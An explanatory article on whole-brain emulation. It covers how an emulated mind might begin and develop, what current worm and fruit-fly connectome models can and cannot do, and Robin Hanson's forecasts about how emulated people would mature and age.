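# How Emulated Minds Might Develop: Senses, Upbringing and Social Understanding in Whole-Brain Emulations

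## Emulated brains and the ways one could begin life

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on a computer that also supplies some kind of body and surroundings. People usually imagine a scanned adult who wakes up in the machine with a personality, a language and a lifetime of memories. But an emulation could also start from a child's brain, or without a finished brain, and would then have to learn to see, speak, trust people and make decisions on its own inside the computer. Its development would depend on how brains develop in general and on what its makers let it experience.

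### Emulation, simulation and trained networks

The standard definitions come from a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its authors, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causal dynamics behind them. Their formal version describes a system by a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and yields outputs O by a rule g:

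x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states. Brains do not quite fit this strict definition, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, under which an emulation may drift from its original as long as its errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that it does something the original might well have done.

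*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) trained on one person's diary. The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or find no memory of it.

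Trained neural networks in general are not brain emulations, despite their name. Their designers choose an arrangement of simple units, and training adjusts the links between units until the output fits the examples. No unit represents a particular neuron in a particular brain. Usage of the term "brain simulator" varies a little. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, denies that language models are brain simulators, but told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that "in a sense" they are. Both times, Schons said they are not emulations because their architecture is different.

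The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. In the first round, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The resulting model may predict brain activity very well. Although "digital twin" sounds like an emulation, the model would be a simulation, because imaging from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons or the connections between them.

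No human emulation exists. Researchers have complete wiring maps for a roundworm and a fruit fly, and models built on the fly's map reproduce a few isolated behaviours, but Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Schons describes a human-scale simulation run at Fudan University in China in 2024, which simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time. The researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly were three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away.

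### The parts of a brain and the abilities that develop

A neuron, or nerve cell, gathers electrical input from other neurons until it reaches a threshold, then sends a brief pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. At the end of the fibre is a synapse, a junction where the spike triggers a response in the next cell. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Mineault presents it as a large table in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table doesn't include how strong each synapse is, how long it takes to pass on a signal, or how easily each neuron fires, so engineers have to measure these separately or estimate them.

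A connectome also records the brain at a single moment, and brains change. Plasticity is lasting change in neurons and their connections caused by activity and experience. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how much plasticity they include, from completely fixed networks, to short-lived changes, to rules that adjust a synapse according to the timing of spikes, to the growth of new connections and the pruning of old ones. They require the last grade for even a minimal brain emulation.

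Plasticity varies with age. A critical period is a stretch of development in which a certain experience shapes a brain circuit far more than it does later. Much of that experience comes through the body. Embodiment is the link between a brain and a real or simulated body that senses an environment and acts on it. Sandberg and Bostrom outline two versions, a virtual body in a virtual world and a physical body that the emulation controls through an interface. They think a bare emulation might run for a short while without either kind of body, but they consider embodiment and communication important for a human mind over the long term.

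Other people are also part of that environment. Social cognition covers the abilities used to recognise, understand, trust and deal with other minds. It includes theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour from their beliefs, wishes and intentions. A child who has it understands that her brother will look for the biscuits in the cupboard where he left them, even though she has since moved them.

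Independence means the ability to form one's own judgements and aims and to act on them without direction from a caregiver or operator. An emulation can be independent even if somebody else controls the computer it runs on, just as a patient who needs a ventilator can still think for herself. Disobedience is poor evidence of independence, because a two-year-old may refuse to put on his shoes without having weighed any reasons, and an adult may follow an order because she has thought it over and agrees. A very intelligent system could also lack independence if it solved hard problems but never formed an aim of its own.

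### Four starting points

How many of these abilities an emulation brings with it depends on where it starts.

An adult donor has already learned a language and spent years dealing with people, and a successful emulation would keep most of the donor's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom expect some amnesia for the time just before the scan, because a scan of preserved tissue records structure and misses whatever the brain was holding only as ongoing activity. The emulation would still have ordinary adult learning ahead of it, along with any maturation the donor had not finished. Kaiser, in an article on the developing connectome, describes human development as continuing into adulthood. The emulation may also have to learn to use its body again. If engineers scan the brain and attach a generic spinal cord, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the two could need months of subjective time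 (time as the emulation experiences it) to adapt to each other, and the simulated body would be more or less paralysed during that period.

An early scan starts from the brain of a child or a fetus. With the destructive scanning methods that Sandberg and Bostrom consider technically simplest, the donor would already have died. Even an emulation scanned shortly before birth would inherit a lot. Bauer, Zubler and colleagues point out in *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* that development in the womb must set up circuits well enough to support a core of behaviours after birth. First words, attachments to particular people and the critical periods of childhood would still lie ahead, and the software would have to simulate them correctly. A scan at six would already include a first language, but adolescence would still have to be simulated.

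A grown emulation has no donor brain. The program simulates development from the embryo on, including the steps that build the brain. EuroStemCell's *Unlocking Nature’s Secrets for Building the Human Brain* describes how a single layer of cells has to produce billions more at the right times and places, and how these must then move, arrange themselves and connect. The result would also stretch the definition of emulation, because there is no original for it to behave like. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other, from a species-generic one, which shows the full human range of behaviour and learning. A grown emulation could only be species-generic, which makes mistakes harder to spot because nobody could say how this person ought to have turned out.

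A composite emulation is a brain averaged from many scans. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional example, Emma, who begins in an incoherent state. The donors are all adults, but each stored what they learned in their own pattern of synapses. Averaging those patterns would probably keep what people share, such as the layout of brain regions, and blur what each person knew. Such an emulation might start with adult anatomy but still have to develop a working mind as it runs, through a process unlike any child's development.

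### Growing a brain without a scan

The online essay *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* makes the case for the grown emulation, though its author calls the idea very speculative and claims no expertise. The essay argues that an emulation is of little use unless it can learn, and that learning requires forming and pruning connections, a part of brain development that continues in adults. Anyone who builds a useful emulation therefore has to simulate some development anyway, and simulating it from the very start "might not be that much harder".

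The plan is to build up in layers, using simulations of chemistry to model proteins, then proteins to model organelles, organelles to model whole cells, and cells to model a growing brain. At each layer the builders would fit the simulation to laboratory data, then train a model to imitate it with less computation, so they never have to run all the chemistry at once. The author expects this to need less data than fitting each cell type directly, because a simulation made of millions of identical parts has few separate parameters to set. The builders would start with roundworms and end with humans, partly to avoid creating minds that suffer.

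The first half of the argument holds up well. Sandberg and Bostrom reached a similar view in 2008. They thought an emulation meant to run for a few days could ignore the birth of new neurons, which is slow, but that the remodelling of branches and synapses is probably important to learning even in an adult. The word "much" is the problem, because remodelling makes small changes to a brain whose regions, cell types and long-distance connections are already in place, and a scan measures all of these. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that remodelling would require modelling the geometry and mechanics of neurons, which would take little extra computing. For new cells they listed further requirements, including data on what triggers the cells' birth, a record of what type each is turning into, and possibly a model of how tissues form. These requirements were for the small number of new neurons in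 an adult, whereas an embryo has to make all of its neurons.

Growth also depends on gene activity, which is one level of detail below what most participants at the 2007 workshop guessed an emulation would need. They guessed somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model of the chemicals inside each cell. The essay presents the small size of the genome, about 750 megabytes, as encouraging, but a short program can take a long time to run. Hiesinger argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that the genome contains no picture of the finished product and that growth allows no shortcuts. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his account, in which each step changes which genes become active next and "may not be possible ever again". If so, an early error in a simulated embryo would affect all later development.

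Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of a bacterium stripped down to its essential genes, fewer than 500 of them. The cycle lasts 105 minutes, and Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, puts the computing time at six days. At that rate, about 80 times slower than life, simulating nine months would take about 60 years, even for one very simple cell. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of the scanless plan, which would replace each detailed layer with a less computationally demanding model before building the next.

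The number of cells looks like a smaller obstacle. *TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of half a trillion "agents", software objects that can each represent a cell or part of one and that react only to their neighbours. The paper estimates that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and that each might need several hundred agents, or perhaps ten times as many in total as were simulated. But the agents need rules, and nobody knows the rules for a whole human brain. Work on these rules is at the scale of single neurons and small groups. In one study announced by the University of Surrey, researchers tuned a model of growing neurons until it matched real ones from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and its accuracy depended on the quality of the data. So the essay is probably right that learning and growth share mechanisms, and much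 too hopeful about how much they share. An early scan would avoid the need to simulate the hardest stage of development, but childhood would still have to be simulated.

### What an operator could change

An emulation's operators would control its upbringing more than any parent can, whichever start they chose. They would decide which senses it has, since every sight, sound and touch would pass through software they run. They could leave out smell, add a sense that humans lack, or play back the same recorded morning twice. They would also choose its company, which could be human caregivers, other emulations, artificial characters, or nobody.

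The length of an emulated childhood would depend on how fast the emulation runs. At a hundred times the normal rate, eighteen years of subjective time would pass in about 66 days. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so one year of childhood would take 120 calendar years. A fast emulation would also need companions that run as fast as it does, or it would in effect grow up alone. To a child running at a hundred times the normal rate, a human carer's ten-second delay in answering would feel like about a quarter of an hour.

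Operators could also copy an emulation at any age, producing two children who share a past but live separate lives from then on. Bradley and Saad expect copying to take relatively little computing, because creating an emulation would take vastly more than running one. Operators could also reset an emulation to an earlier saved state, erasing whatever it had learned since.

### What can stand in for an emulated child

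No emulated child exists to observe, so claims about how one would develop have to rely on other evidence, such as studies of living brains. Those studies apply only if the emulation reproduces the processes that drive development. A model could reproduce a minute of adult brain activity almost perfectly and still not mature as a human brain does, because its synapses did not form and disappear as real ones do.

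Simulated worms, flies and pieces of mouse brain show what engineers can run, but the models still lack essential parts, and extending these results to people requires extrapolating from small brains to a large one that rewires itself for years. Nobody has seen an emulated person live or age, so forecasts of how they would do so rely on the assumption that human psychology survives the move into a computer. Rearing experiments come closest to the control that an operator would have over an emulation. Researchers fix everything that a young animal or an artificial system can experience and then test what it has learned, but applying the results to a human brain means generalizing from another species, a dish of neurons or an artificial network.

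Children who grew up without sight, language or steady care had human brains, but their deprivations often came with illness, hunger or neglect, so it takes some guesswork to say what did the damage. Adults cut off from their senses, their bodies or other people are the best guide to an adult scan that wakes up in a poor virtual world. These adults lost something their brains had used for decades, whereas an emulation that was grown rather than scanned from an adult might never have had it.

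## Simulated animal brains built so far, and what they lack for development

The closest things to emulations are models of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Engineers have run both in simulated bodies. The models can crawl, groom or start to feed, but they represent fully grown animals.

### Worm models

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its first connectome in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. OpenWorm, an open community project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm body that can crawl and has muscles that respond to simulated neurons. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body touches affects the brain.

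In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, signals travel both ways between brain and body. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane), and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. As the simulated worm moves, the concentration of a chemical around it changes, which alters its neurons' activity, and it zigzags towards the source as real worms do.

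Zhao and colleagues also compared which neurons tend to be active together in the model and in recordings from living worms, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. They had already adjusted the model's synapses until its activity resembled real activity, so this result mostly shows that the model can fit the data. Living worms learn to approach smells that came with food and to avoid ones that came with harm, which neither model does.

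Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling any of the biology. The networks could forecast neural activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that forecasting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, these networks are simulations, not emulations.

### How the fly model works

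Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult female fly, with about 50 million synapses. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron i has a voltage v<sub>i</sub>, which rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and an input g<sub>i</sub>, which adds up what other neurons have recently sent it. Two equations describe how these change:

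dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = (g<sub>i</sub> − (v<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg<sub>i</sub>/dt = −g<sub>i</sub> / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage towards a level that depends on the input, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If there is no input, the voltage leaks back to rest. The second makes the input itself fade, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches a threshold of −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops back to −52 mV, where it stays for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input of every neuron it connects to. A spike from neuron j changes the input of neuron i by

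w<sub>ij</sub> = s<sub>j</sub> × A<sub>ij</sub> × 0.275 mV

Here A<sub>ij</sub> is the synapse count from the connectome, and s<sub>j</sub> is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Software estimates the sign by using microscope images to predict which chemical each neuron releases.

For example, suppose neuron j excites neuron i through 100 synapses. One spike adds 27.5 mV to the input, but the input fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV needed to reach the threshold. If j fires again 10 milliseconds later, the second rise adds to what remains of the first, and neuron i fires.

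Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275 mV. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through. The other electrical values came from earlier studies and were the same for every neuron. Each run simulated one second of brain activity and took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

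The model is crude, but one test shows that its results depend on the wiring. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths and stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 fired in 1 of 100 runs, whereas it had fired in every run with the real strengths.

### What the 91% measured

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% agreed. Each prediction was about a single type of neuron, such as whether it responds to sugar or water, or whether switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis.

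A large share of the model's tested predictions came from one experiment. The researchers bred flies in which light would switch on one type of neuron at a time, tested 106 types, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted the proboscis anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because only 14 types had any effect, guessing "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model did much better at the harder task of identifying those 14 types, finding 10 where that guess would have found none. On the predictions tested outside this experiment, its accuracy was 84%.

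The model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which real flies use to start feeding. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by stopping that neuron from suppressing others. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so the second neuron has no activity for Phantom to inhibit. The results also depend on guesses about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the share of false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

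The same percentage appeared in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Shiu had joined, used the model to control a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but gave no source. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system in detail but gave no accuracy figure. The 91% most likely comes from the 2024 paper. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons in a brain without a body, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

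### Giving the fly a body

In Eon's demonstration, the fly walks towards food by taste, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, then walks on and starts to eat. Its body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model computes the response, a few output neurons steer the body, and the body's new position changes what the fly senses.

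The connection between the output neurons and the legs matters most for judging the simulated fly. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon Systems used a handful of them. Two control turning, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. It also describes the simulated fly's vision as somewhat "decorative", because activity in the visual neurons has little effect on its behaviour.

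Eon had to improvise this connection because the connectome it used stops at the neck. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Checking and correcting it took 44 person-years, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. With this map, engineers can follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, though they still need a model of the muscles.

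Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo (2026) described one project in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and the resulting activity presses the game's controls. In another, the fly brain steered Super Mario, who repeatedly bumped into walls. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensing to acting. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained on a single song and hardly used what it saw. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome, which can learn the game regardless of the wiring underneath.

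### The digital sphinx

In the "digital sphinx" experiment, researchers connected a model based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, and the body moved convincingly. The name refers to the mythical sphinx, which has a human head on a lion's body.

A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for moving six of them. The fly-like movement must have come from the body model and from whatever translated the worm's signals into steps. Someone who saw only the animation could not tell that the brain was a worm's and not a fly's.

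This is why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. If, for example, a faithful model walked convincingly 95% of the time and an unfaithful one with well-trained leg controllers did so 80% of the time, a convincing walk would raise the odds that the model is faithful by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2. The shuffling test is far more informative because the real wiring made MN9 fire in every run and random wiring did so in 1% of runs, which favours the real wiring by a factor of about 100.

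The sphinx shows that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, is very weak evidence about what Eon's fly brain does. The brain does contribute to grooming, which starts because activity travels along the same route as in a living fly, and a worm's connectome has no such route. Emulated children would raise the same problem. A trained speech or movement program between the brain and the world might produce much of a child's convincing chat and play, and the brain itself could be developing badly without anybody noticing. To test for this, researchers would have to change the brain or its experience and check whether the behaviour changes as it would in a real child.

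### Adding a rule for learning

The fly model's connections never change. If someone punished the fly each time it smelled an attractive odour, its response on trial 21 would be the same as on trial 1, apart from some randomness in how the program stimulates the neurons. Andregg wants to give the fly "a rich environment", but no environment can have a lasting effect on this model.

A simple plasticity rule would change that. Each time the odour and the punishment occur together, the program multiplies the connection's strength by 0.95. After n pairings the strength is

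w<sub>n</sub> = 0.95<sup>n</sup> × w<sub>0</sub>

After 20 pairings it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36% of what it was at the start.

The fly's behaviour can change more suddenly than this, because a neuron fires only when its voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the connection has 100 synapses and the odour makes the first neuron fire steadily 100 times a second. At first this makes the second neuron fire too. At about the fourteenth pairing, when the connection has lost half its strength, the second neuron's voltage no longer reaches the threshold of −45 mV and it stops firing. The fly then stops approaching the odour, even though the last pairing weakened the connection no more than the earlier ones did.

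The rule is far too simple for a real animal. It can only weaken connections, so the fly would never get over a bad experience. It also needs a signal that punishment has occurred. In flies, certain neurons that release dopamine provide this signal, and the *Doom* project stimulates two of them whenever the player takes damage. But the 2024 model treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory neurons. Stimulating them would make other neurons fire, but the fly would learn nothing unless the program also had a rule by which dopamine changes connections.

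### What else a growing brain needs

The 5% rule also cannot create a connection, because two neurons that share no synapses have an entry of zero in the table, and multiplying zero by 0.95 gives zero. A model of a developing brain therefore needs further rules for which neurons can reach each other, when they connect and when they separate. Maps of animals at different ages give some idea of what these rules must produce. In *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*, Dattaro describes the connectome of a six-hour-old fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. The adult brain has more than 40 times as many neurons. Researchers also have worm connectomes from five stages of development. But maps of different animals don't show the steps by which a single brain changes as it grows, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers still largely cannot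 track such changes reliably.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, often for much longer than a single spike lasts. The fly model leaves them out, which causes errors even within one second of activity. For example, it wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Usnea plays no part in feeding. Usnea probably works by releasing a neuropeptide, one of a large family of signalling molecules. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in Usnea that cells need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silent. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any of them. Data are also scarce, because researchers have good sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

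Hormones act more slowly still. After mating, a female fly lays more eggs and refuses other males for a while, because proteins in the male's seminal fluid change how her brain responds. Eon's fly would react to a male the same way before and after mating. Human puberty depends on hormones that act for years, and an emulation scanned at age six would need all of those hormones.

Sleep is part of growing up even in worms, which sleep each time they moult as larvae. Some of the recordings that Simeon and colleagues used came from sleeping worms, so their networks may have learned patterns of sleeping brain activity. Learning those patterns is different from modelling what sleep does to the brain. A model could go quiet every night without any change to its synapses, which would reproduce only the appearance of sleep.

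Some models do include learning. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its own sensory signals. They call the resulting model the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one circuit and one kind of learning in a brain that has already formed. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features, no model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

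Builders could add each missing process as a separate rule, like the 5% rule above. Getting the rules right is harder, because small errors compound over a childhood. If the true figure were 4% instead of 5%, the connection would keep 44% of its strength after 20 pairings instead of 36%, a difference that might be hard to notice. After 200 pairings, it would be about eight times as strong as in the model. To catch such errors, researchers would need recordings that last for much of an animal's life, and the longest recordings in any species are at least a hundred times too short.

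### Whether an emulation needs a body

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in 2008 that an emulation would need the brain and some parts of the body, but not a complete simulated body. In their view, the body would supply the brain with sensations and carry out its commands, and a simplified one might be good enough. They thought the brain could adapt over some months to a body that didn't quite match, such as one with a generic spinal cord.

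Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a model can isolate the brain or must cover the whole body and nervous system, and say that only experiments can settle it. Several of their points suggest that the body does more than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. Hormones and other signalling molecules reach the brain from the rest of the body, so a model that supplies only sights, sounds and touch leaves out part of the brain's input. They also want to use bodies to test models, because two models might predict recorded brain activity equally well, and differences might appear only when each has to control a body and deal with the results.

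Recent work on flies strengthens the case for a detailed body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord that also records which body parts the neurons serve. The neurons that control a body part mostly get their strongest input from sensors in that part, while the central brain has only weak influence. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, thinks that "most actions are probably driven by these local loops" and compares earlier connectomes to a brain in a vat. If she is right, a fly brain attached to generic legs lacks much of what makes a fly walk. The map shows wiring, though, and researchers have yet to test most of these loops in living flies. Wilson also leaves open whether human behaviour is organised this way.

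However, the 2024 fly model made its predictions about feeding and grooming without a body. The definition of an emulation also doesn't require a body, and even Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation might run briefly without one.

The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. A brain that runs for one second needs input, which a program can supply without a body, but one that develops for years also needs to act and find out what happens, because that is how it learns which sensations it caused itself. Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that a brain would adapt to an imperfect body also depends on plasticity. Eon's fly has none, so the engineers had to adjust the connection between brain and body themselves. An emulated infant would need plasticity to learn from even a perfect body, but with it the infant might learn to use a rather crude one, much as babies learn to use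 bodies that keep changing size.

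## Forecasts of how emulated people would mature and age

Simulated worms and flies can't show how a person would change over decades inside a computer, so writers have tried to forecast it by applying what researchers know about people to a situation nobody has been in. The most detailed forecast is *The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The book describes a future in which brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap enough to replace most human workers.

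### People in a new environment

Hanson assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy the emulations and run them at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. Under these assumptions, an emulation is a person in strange surroundings, and Hanson uses standard economics, psychology and sociology to predict how such people would behave. In the book's *Introduction* and first chapters, Hanson expects nearly all of them to stay close to the normal range of human psychology. Most would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, and would live in virtual reality at about a thousand times human speed. Their era might last a year or two of calendar time, which would feel like millennia to them.

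The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), described the reasoning behind many of these predictions: humans typically do X in situation Y, emulations are copies of humans, so emulations will typically do X in situation Y too. Caplan also complained that the analysis tacitly assumes emulations are just as human as anyone else. That assumption is reasonable for a faithful scan of an adult, because the emulation has to behave as the original brain would. The bigger problem is that situation Y may be one no human has been in. There is evidence about how a long career affects people by age 60, but none about how living to 300 or growing up in a week would affect them.

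Hanson was modest about the forecast as a whole. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the book's estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, thought the scenario had much less than a 50% chance of happening.

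Hanson assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, which would leave a great demand for emulated workers. That assumption now looks doubtful, because language models already write software and hold long conversations, while the Allen Institute puts a human emulation a few decades away. If other programs do the work, employers have little reason to create billions of emulated staff, and Hanson's predictions about how employers would raise, train and retire them become much less likely. The predictions about how a single mind changes with age don't depend on that assumption.

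### The most productive age

Hanson estimates that people today are most productive between ages 40 and 50, and that emulations would be most productive at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries. An emulation could keep gaining experience without physical decline, until its mind became too inflexible to compete.

Newer data fit the lower end of that range. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, peaks near age 20, but career success tends to peak between 55 and 60, according to a 2025 study quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *Ready, Fire, Aim*. For the study, the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski drew on ten earlier studies and looked at traits such as financial literacy, moral reasoning and cognitive empathy, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*. Knowledge and judgement probably make up for much of the lost speed.

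There are no data for the upper end, but a simple model shows what it would take. Suppose somebody starts work at 20, that skill rises towards a ceiling with a time constant of a years, and that flexibility fades with a time constant of b years. After t years of work, productivity is proportional to

P(t) = (1 − e<sup>−t/a</sup>) × e<sup>−t/b</sup>

and it peaks at t = a × ln(1 + b/a). If a is 15 and b is 100, the peak comes after about 31 years, at age 51. If flexibility fades ten times more slowly, the peak moves only to 83, because by then there is little left to learn. To peak at 260, the worker would also need a job with a time constant of about a century, so that skill was still rising long after a human career would have ended. Hanson does say that the peak would depend on the job, but few jobs today are like that.

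Hanson also expects emulations' character to change with age much as people's does. Older emulations would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less, commit fewer crimes, and be more trusting, conscientious and open. They could be more open even while losing mental flexibility, because an old emulation could be eager to learn something new and still be bad at it. Some of this mellowing may come from an ageing body. If operators kept a 20-year-old's simulated hormones as they were on the day of the scan, the emulation might gain sixty years of experience and keep some of a young adult's temper.

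Two of Hanson's other predictions imply that emulations would be less mature than their ages suggest. Operators might reset a depressed or lovesick emulation to a version saved before the trouble began, so it would never learn from getting through a bad period. And most emulations at any moment would be "spurs", copies made for a few hours' work and then ended or retired. A spur's experience would add nothing to the mind it came from, so a group of copies could do a million hours of work while its longest-lived member remembered only a small part of it.

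### Whether learning makes minds inflexible

Hanson thinks emulations would lose flexibility even without physical ageing. Within a few subjective centuries they could no longer compete with younger ones, and in an interview with MIT Hanson estimated that a useful career would last perhaps one century. They would then stop running or retire to a slower speed. Because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, a retiree at human speed would cost a thousandth as much as a typical worker. But if the era lasted two years, that retiree would experience at most two more years of it, while former colleagues would live through 2.7 years every day.

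Hanson's reason is a general hypothesis that the more a complex system adapts to one context, the more fragile it becomes and the harder it is to adapt to another. He sees this pattern in animal brains, species, product designs and especially software, which companies often replace because it has become too hard to change.

Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, disagrees about both brains and software. Human minds decline because neurons die, hormones run low and the brain becomes inflamed, and Lemire sees no reason for a computer program to decline in these ways. Well-maintained software also improves with age. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has had over 14,000 contributors and grown to over 20 million lines of code, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Programmers keep such code flexible by dividing it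 into modules, so that a change to one rarely breaks another. Lemire thinks brains are modular too, and expects older artificial minds to be better than younger ones at most things.

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. The architecture gets harder to change as more content builds up around it. On this view, Linux has lasted because its core design still suits what people use it for. Hanson has kept to this position. The notes to a 2025 podcast, Filiatrault's *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, give Hanson's view that reorganising old code delays rot but cannot prevent it.

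Linux is a weak counterexample for emulations, because programmers can read Linux and rewrite the parts that no longer work, whereas in Hanson's scenario nobody understands an emulated brain well enough to do that. But the human evidence for Hanson's hypothesis is also weak. One commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that muscle and liver cells decline with age too, although their tasks never change, so it would be strange if the brain alone declined for a different reason. Another mentioned the old observation that scientists tend to die before they give up an outdated theory, which looks more like an effect of having learned the theory too well.

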